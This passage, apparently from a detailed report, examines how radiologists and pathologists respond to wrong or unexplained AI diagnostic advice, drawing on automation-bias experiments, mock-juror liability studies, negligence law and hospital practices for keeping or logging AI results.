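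False marks can still mislead people who lack the knowledge to reject them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some that an AI had falsely marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

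Time pressure and confidence might also matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half the images in each round, they had ten seconds. Pathologists make these estimates to check that a sample has enough tumor cells for a genetic test to work. The researchers used 25% as the cutoff.

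The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But when its advice led participants to the other side of the 25% cutoff, they abandoned 38 correct answers (7% of all 560 estimates made with AI) and corrected only 29 wrong ones. The 7% can't be compared directly with Pesapane's 36%, because Pesapane's team divided by the cases with wrong advice and Rosbach's by all cases. Some participants might also have crossed the cutoff on a second attempt without any AI.

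Time pressure made participants move slightly further toward the AI's estimate, from 48% to 54% on a measure similar to the weight of advice. They abandoned a correct answer 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. In those cases, their final estimates were further off under time pressure (28 points compared with 19), but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could be chance. The ten-second countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a long worklist.

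Participants relied on the AI less if they had more experience or were more confident in their first estimate, though the effect of confidence was barely significant. Those who felt more confident after seeing the AI's estimate had relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that this confidence may increase reliance, but it could just as well result from adopting the AI's answer.

Averages may also combine people who resist wrong advice with people who accept it. In the "CHEST-AI" and "Dr. S. Johnson" experiment by Gaube and colleagues, each radiologist saw only two cases with wrong advice, and 28% got both right while another 28% got both wrong. These figures are very weak evidence of lasting differences between radiologists, because if all of them had the same 50% chance of resisting wrong advice, 25% would get both right and 25% would get both wrong.

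Yu and colleagues have better evidence, because each of their 140 radiologists read 60 cases. After they adjusted for chance variation, the half who benefited most from AI improved by about 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the other half got worse by about 0.4. The effects of older detection software may have differed more between readers. In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues that Roy and colleagues summarize, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least skilled readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most skilled. If Povyakalo and colleagues measured skill and the software's effect on the same cases, some of that difference could be the statistical illusion that Yu and colleagues warn about.

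Researchers have tested few of these explanations directly. Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to watch videos about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both, but the videos made no significant difference. The evidence on experience and confidence comes from comparing people who already differed in them, and the evidence on marks and missing marks comes from comparing different cases. None of these experiments varied how often the AI was wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, likewise concludes that researchers have studied few factors.

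### Whether planted errors overstate the problem

The AI was wrong in 27% to 30% of the main cases in the three planted-error experiments on mammograms, and in 47% of Taib's cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* and AuntMinnieEurope's article both caution against applying such figures to ordinary practice. But the harm from wrong advice depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often experts follow it when it is. Test sets exaggerate how often the AI misses a disease, but not necessarily how often experts follow its wrong advice.

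Frequent errors may make experts more careful. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues limited the number of wrong suggestions, and made most of them small, because they feared that radiologists would otherwise stop trusting the AI. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct results in a row has less reason to be on guard than one who has just caught several mistakes. But no patient depended on the answers in these tests, and people may take less care when nobody can be harmed.

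In Taib's test set, 14 of the 40 flags (35%) were false alarms, compared with about 95% in the earlier screening example.

The choice of cases also helps explain why studies of AI assistance reach different conclusions. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts Taib's results with a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in detecting cancer. Pesapane attributes the difference to the person reading alongside the AI. A simpler explanation is that the researchers deliberately included cancers the AI had missed, which made up 35% of the cancers in Taib's test set.

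### What doubt protects against and what it costs

To estimate roughly what these errors could mean in a clinic, suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The AI marks 54 of the cancers and misses six, and a radiologist working alone would overlook about eight of the 54. If leaving a cancer unmarked lowers the radiologist's chance of finding it by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's study, the AI would cause the radiologist to overlook about two of the six cancers it missed. The table compares four ways of using the AI.

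| How the radiologist uses the AI | Cancers lost | Cancers gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismisses marks but trusts missing marks | 1.9 | 0 | −1.9 |
| Accepts half the marks on overlooked cancers and trusts missing marks | 1.9 | 4.1 | +2.1 |
| Accepts half the marks on overlooked cancers and searches unmarked areas as usual | 0 | 4.1 | +4.1 |

Radiologists do worst when they doubt the AI's marks but trust the absence of a mark. They could easily learn to do this from years of false alarms, since they rarely find out about a cancer that both they and the AI missed. With these numbers, a radiologist who trusts the absence of a mark has to accept about a quarter of the AI's marks on cancers they overlooked just to do as well as they would without AI.

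The 32-point figure comes from ten readers and 14 cancers, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. The table also leaves out healthy women, who can benefit when a radiologist trusts a missing mark. In the Swedish trial, when both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI did not, only one in 40 of the women recalled had cancer. A radiologist who always disregards a missing mark will find a few more cancers but also call back many healthy women.

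Doubting marks can also slow readers down. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's readers took a median of 34 seconds over a mammogram with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds when there were none. Readers who doubt right and wrong advice equally also discard correct findings along with the errors. Experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in most of these experiments, but experts may benefit less from AI than non-experts do, according to the review of 45 studies.

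Doubt is most useful when a tool's performance changes without warning. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by Hall, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of scans that represent its own patients. Such tests could reveal a decline without requiring radiologists to distrust every result.

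## How liability and record-keeping change the cost of disagreeing

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI also has to consider the consequences if the report is wrong. Mezrich, a doctor quoted in Health Imaging, says the law treats detection software that supports radiologists' decisions as their instrument rather than a colleague. The radiologist is therefore legally responsible for the software's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of radiologists expected to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

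AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases since 2010 averaged about $344,000.

### Defending the decision later

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI takes a legal risk whether they accept its result or overrule it. If they accept an unexplained result, they may be unable to justify it in court. If they overrule it and the hospital has stored the result, a lawyer can later point to the AI's mark on the spot they dismissed.

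Under English law, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion is logical. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that doctors shouldn't have to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average. It argues that such a duty should arise only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE, which issues guidance to the National Health Service, has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the tool gave this result.

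A tool that gives only a score would fail that last condition, so its opacity would help protect a radiologist who overruled it. Opacity could also count against a radiologist who accepted the score, since the paper argues that the lack of a visible reason may oblige the doctor to investigate further when a mistake could be grave. These are arguments about how judges should apply the law to AI, and courts may not adopt them.

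According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, some American legal scholars examined eight scenarios and concluded that the safest use of medical AI was to confirm what a doctor already intended to do, because the law protects doctors who follow standard care. That advice is of little use to a radiologist whom the AI has contradicted.

### How mock jurors judge an overruled flag

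In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how potential jurors would judge a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI flag. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and another 682 read about a missed cancer. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the case. The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version, and participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who said no, and so sided with the patient.

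| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Support for the radiologist was 17 percentage points lower in one case and 14 in the other when the radiologist overruled a correct flag than when no AI was used. If the AI had missed the abnormality too, support was not significantly higher than with no AI. So the AI could hurt the defense but did little to help it, unless participants also learned its error rate.

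Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often think of AI as magic that gets everything right. That belief would explain why the error rates made such a difference in the brain-bleed case. They seemed to matter less in the cancer case, where about 136 people read each version and the drops of 6 and 7 points could easily be due to chance.

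Many radiologists could cite an error rate among flags much higher than 50%. In the Scottish screening program, about 99% of the flags on scans that radiologists had cleared were false alarms. A jury that heard that figure might be more sympathetic to the radiologist than these participants were, but it might also question the hospital's decision to buy the tool.

The extra risk of losing a lawsuit should make radiologists somewhat more willing to follow up a flag. For the typical radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, follow-up was worthwhile above a 33% chance of disease. Suppose radiologists dislike misses only because they fear losing in court, and overruling a flag makes a miss 30% worse, in line with the rise from 56.3% to 72.9%. The threshold then falls to 28%. That would change some close decisions, but it wouldn't justify following up a flag with a 1% chance of being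 right.

The effect could be larger if a stored flag makes patients more likely to sue. The study couldn't measure this, because every version began with a lawsuit. Radiologists may also overestimate the danger. Bernstein worries that they will practice more defensive medicine, ordering extra scans to protect themselves (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

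Bettelheim's November 2026 Axios article takes its figures of 72.9% and 78.7% from the 2025 study, so they aren't new evidence. The article also reports that the American Medical Association called that month for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

### Reading the scan before and after the AI's result

Bernstein and colleagues used a brain bleed case again in a second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, which the study's 282 adult participants considered online. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The treating doctor then gives a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleed and causes irreversible brain damage.

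In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with its result, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, and 74 of 140 participants (52.9%) sided with the patient. The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study when no AI was involved, which suggests that the extra reading can remove most or all of the added legal risk of overruling a flag.

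Participants probably thought that a radiologist who read the scan twice had taken more care. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. That explanation fits the case poorly, because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions.

The second reading did not help the patient, so it can protect a radiologist in court without making the diagnosis more accurate. The evidence is mixed on whether reading the scan before seeing the AI's result improves accuracy. In an interview with AJMC, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that each practice has to weigh the legal protection against the longer reading time. Many radiologists, including those at Urbanside, already form an opinion before they look at the AI's result. They would presumably need a record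 of this to benefit in court.

### When a doctor rejects advice about treatment

Jurors also seem to prefer that a doctor agree with an AI when the dispute is about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 members of the American public, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries decide for themselves between the two sides' experts.

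In the scenario, an AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and her doctor accepts or rejects the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice as about equally reasonable.

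The AI's recommendation may still have mattered in the second result. A doctor who rejects nonstandard advice gives standard care, which may help their defense as much as rejecting the AI hurts it. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of the AI's recommendation more clearly. The table shows how much higher participants rated the decision when the AI had recommended that dose than when it had recommended the other one.

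| | Doctor gave the standard dose | Doctor gave the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| American public | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| German public | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| German physicians | +0.24 | +0.76 |

The differences of 0.07 for the German public and 0.24 for German physicians could be due to chance. The others are statistically significant, but most are small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation or less. German physicians were especially forgiving of an unusual dose if an AI had recommended it, so a radiologist who overrules an AI might still face the penalty when other doctors judge the decision. But these physicians came from four academic hospitals and may not have had experience as court experts, and choosing a dose is a different task from reading a scan.

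### Whether to keep the AI's result on file

A lawyer can use an AI's result against a radiologist only if somebody has kept it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested whether radiologists treat a result differently when they expect it to stay in the patient's file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

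The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the others, they saw results that they believed came from real AI programs but that the researchers had made up. The results were wrong for 12 patients, four with cancer and eight without. The researchers told the radiologists before one session that the hospital would keep the AI's results, and before another that it wouldn't. In the last session, the radiologists again expected the hospital to keep the results, and a box marked each area that the AI flagged as suspicious.

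| | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Unneeded follow-up when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists followed wrong AI results somewhat less when they expected the hospital to delete the results. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems safer when its result is on record. Their experiment is only thin evidence that deleting AI results protects radiologists' judgment, though it is the basis for that common claim. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had doubted the cover story and hadn't noticed the instructions about keeping or deleting results. The remaining five each read eight false flags, for a total of 40 readings, so the drop from 86.0% to 80.5% in how often they followed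 the AI amounts to about two readings. That drop was statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers was not.

Even if keeping the AI results has a real effect, it is small compared with the harm from wrong results. Radiologists who expected the results to be deleted still missed those four cancers about ten times as often as they had without AI. The box seemed to help more, but the readings with the box always came last, so practice might explain the improvement. Bernstein and colleagues think keeping results would have a larger effect in a clinic, where a radiologist could face a real lawsuit, which is plausible but can't be established with five readers at one site.

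Watts, an imaging manager, calls the difference between keeping and deleting AI suggestions "striking" and urges hospitals to treat them as temporary. He had earlier decided that a 19-hospital system should delete the marks that detection software made on mammograms. If deletion makes radiologists generally less willing to follow the AI, they will also reject more of its correct findings.

Deleting AI results can itself create a legal problem. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that when a hospital fails to preserve information under its control, an English court may assume the information would have hurt the hospital's case. A radiologist who had good reason to overrule a flag would also be unable to show what it looked like.

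According to Parikh and Lexa, some hospitals keep AI findings permanently, and some radiologists there now explain in the report why they disagree with a false AI flag. A specific reason, such as an old scar in the marked area, could help both the next doctor and a court. But Parikh and Lexa consider the practice low-value work that slows radiologists down and causes resentment. At the rate in the earlier screening example, someone reading 100 mammograms a day would have to write about nine explanations.

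### Logging rejected results

A hospital can also record disagreements to monitor the tool. Carey's *ECR: What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings?* (2026) reports that Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, described a pilot by Peter Mildenberger at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026. The pilot would let radiologists reject an AI result in the image archive. Morozov stressed that somebody would have to check the rejections. He wanted a committee with the power to act on them, for example by retraining staff or withdrawing a tool.

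Some in the audience feared that a record of disagreement could count against a radiologist. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist at the consultancy Hardian Health, replied that trends matter more than single cases. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist.

Harvey's rule is a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but a hospital can't use it to determine who is right. Better readers should overrule a tool more often, so the outlier may be the best radiologist in the department. A whole department can also be wrong to reject the same flags, as pairs of readers in Warren and colleagues' study were when they overruled some correct flags. A hospital has to follow up on patients' outcomes to tell good rejections from bad ones.

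Harvey estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports, most of them harmless. At that rate, a department that runs AI on 200 scans a day would have as many as 10 to 20 disagreements to review. Few discrepancies reach the public record, which makes the tools look safer than they are. Harvey said busy radiologists are unlikely to search a manual for the vendor's email address, so the reporting system should be part of the software they already use. But if they report only blatant errors, the log will leave out most of the AI marks they ignore.

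IHE-Europe (2025), part of an organization that develops standards for exchanging medical data, lists a draft standard for recording radiologists' assessments of AI results, open for trial use since June 2025. An IHE proposal describes storing each acceptance or rejection in the image archive and sending the information to the vendor or regulator. This would help developers find faults, but more people could see that a particular radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

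Radiologists understandably fear that a log of their disagreements with the AI could be used against them in a lawsuit, but it could also help them. If the hospital also tracks outcomes, the log would show how often the AI is wrong when it and a radiologist disagree, and mock jurors were more lenient when they knew an error rate. Radiologists who don't keep a log may weaken their defense.

### Professional identity and fear of replacement

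Radiologists might also resist an AI because it threatens their status or jobs, and they do tend to oppose AI that would work without them. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that radiologists there saw a place for AI in reading mammograms under human supervision, and cites earlier studies in which radiologists didn't want it to replace all human readers. Parikh and Lexa warn that giving up control over readings could distress radiologists who know the AI is imperfect. They add that many American radiologists, whose pay depends on how much they read, could lose income if AI took over the normal scans and left them the slow, complex ones.

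These may be reasons to oppose a hospital's plans for AI, but they don't explain why a radiologist dismisses a mark on a particular scan. No experiment appears to have varied the threat to radiologists' jobs or identity and measured how they handled disagreements with AI. The available evidence gives little support to the idea that such threats lead them to dismiss its marks. The Urbanside radiologists, including the breast radiologists who dismissed most of the marks, welcomed new tools. If wounded pride strongly affected diagnoses, the "AI" label in Gaube and colleagues' experiment should have changed them more.

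When the AI flags something that the radiologist has cleared, fear of a lawsuit should favor accepting the flag, while pride should favor rejecting it. When the radiologist finds something that the AI hasn't marked, both motives favor keeping the finding, so those cases can't show which motive is at work.

In the experiment on keeping and deleting results, radiologists agreed with false flags more often when they expected a permanent record, which is consistent with fear of liability. That fear can't explain why the Urbanside breast radiologists dismissed so many marks, since it should have made them more cautious about dismissing them. Years of false alarms can explain the dismissals without assuming that professional pride played a part.

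### What mock jurors can't show about courts

Mock jurors judge a short summary, while real jurors listen to witnesses for days and then have to agree on a verdict. Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass*, which doesn't mention AI, describes an eleven-day trial in Oregon. The jury found a radiologist negligent for missing a mass on a woman's annual scans two years in a row.

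Her husband had turned down several settlement offers because he wanted a public trial, and his lawyers called the verdict rare. Settlements depend on what lawyers and insurers think a jury would do, so a stored AI flag could raise the price of a settlement even if no juror ever saw it.

The vignettes may exaggerate or understate the penalty for overruling an AI. In a real trial, the defense could call experts to explain how many false alarms the tool produces. But the patient's lawyer could show the jury the scan with the AI's mark on it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing it.

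The two radiology studies also covered only cases of missed disease. Neither tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false positive from the AI that led to a harmful biopsy, so they can't show whether accepting or overruling an unexplained result carries more legal risk.

No court appears to have decided whether a radiologist was negligent for overruling or accepting an AI's result. Bettelheim reports that experts know of few precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Lawsuits over medical AI have so far produced rulings about evidence, according to *When Medical AI Reaches the Court*, an October 2026 article in the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent, which makes a navigation system for sinus surgery, in a dispute over redactions in documents. Two patients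 say they had strokes after surgeons using the system injured an artery, and the company denies that its AI was to blame. In March a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm that the plaintiffs say it used to cut off payment for care. Neither ruling settled whether the software had caused harm, and neither case was about a doctor's decision to overrule an AI.
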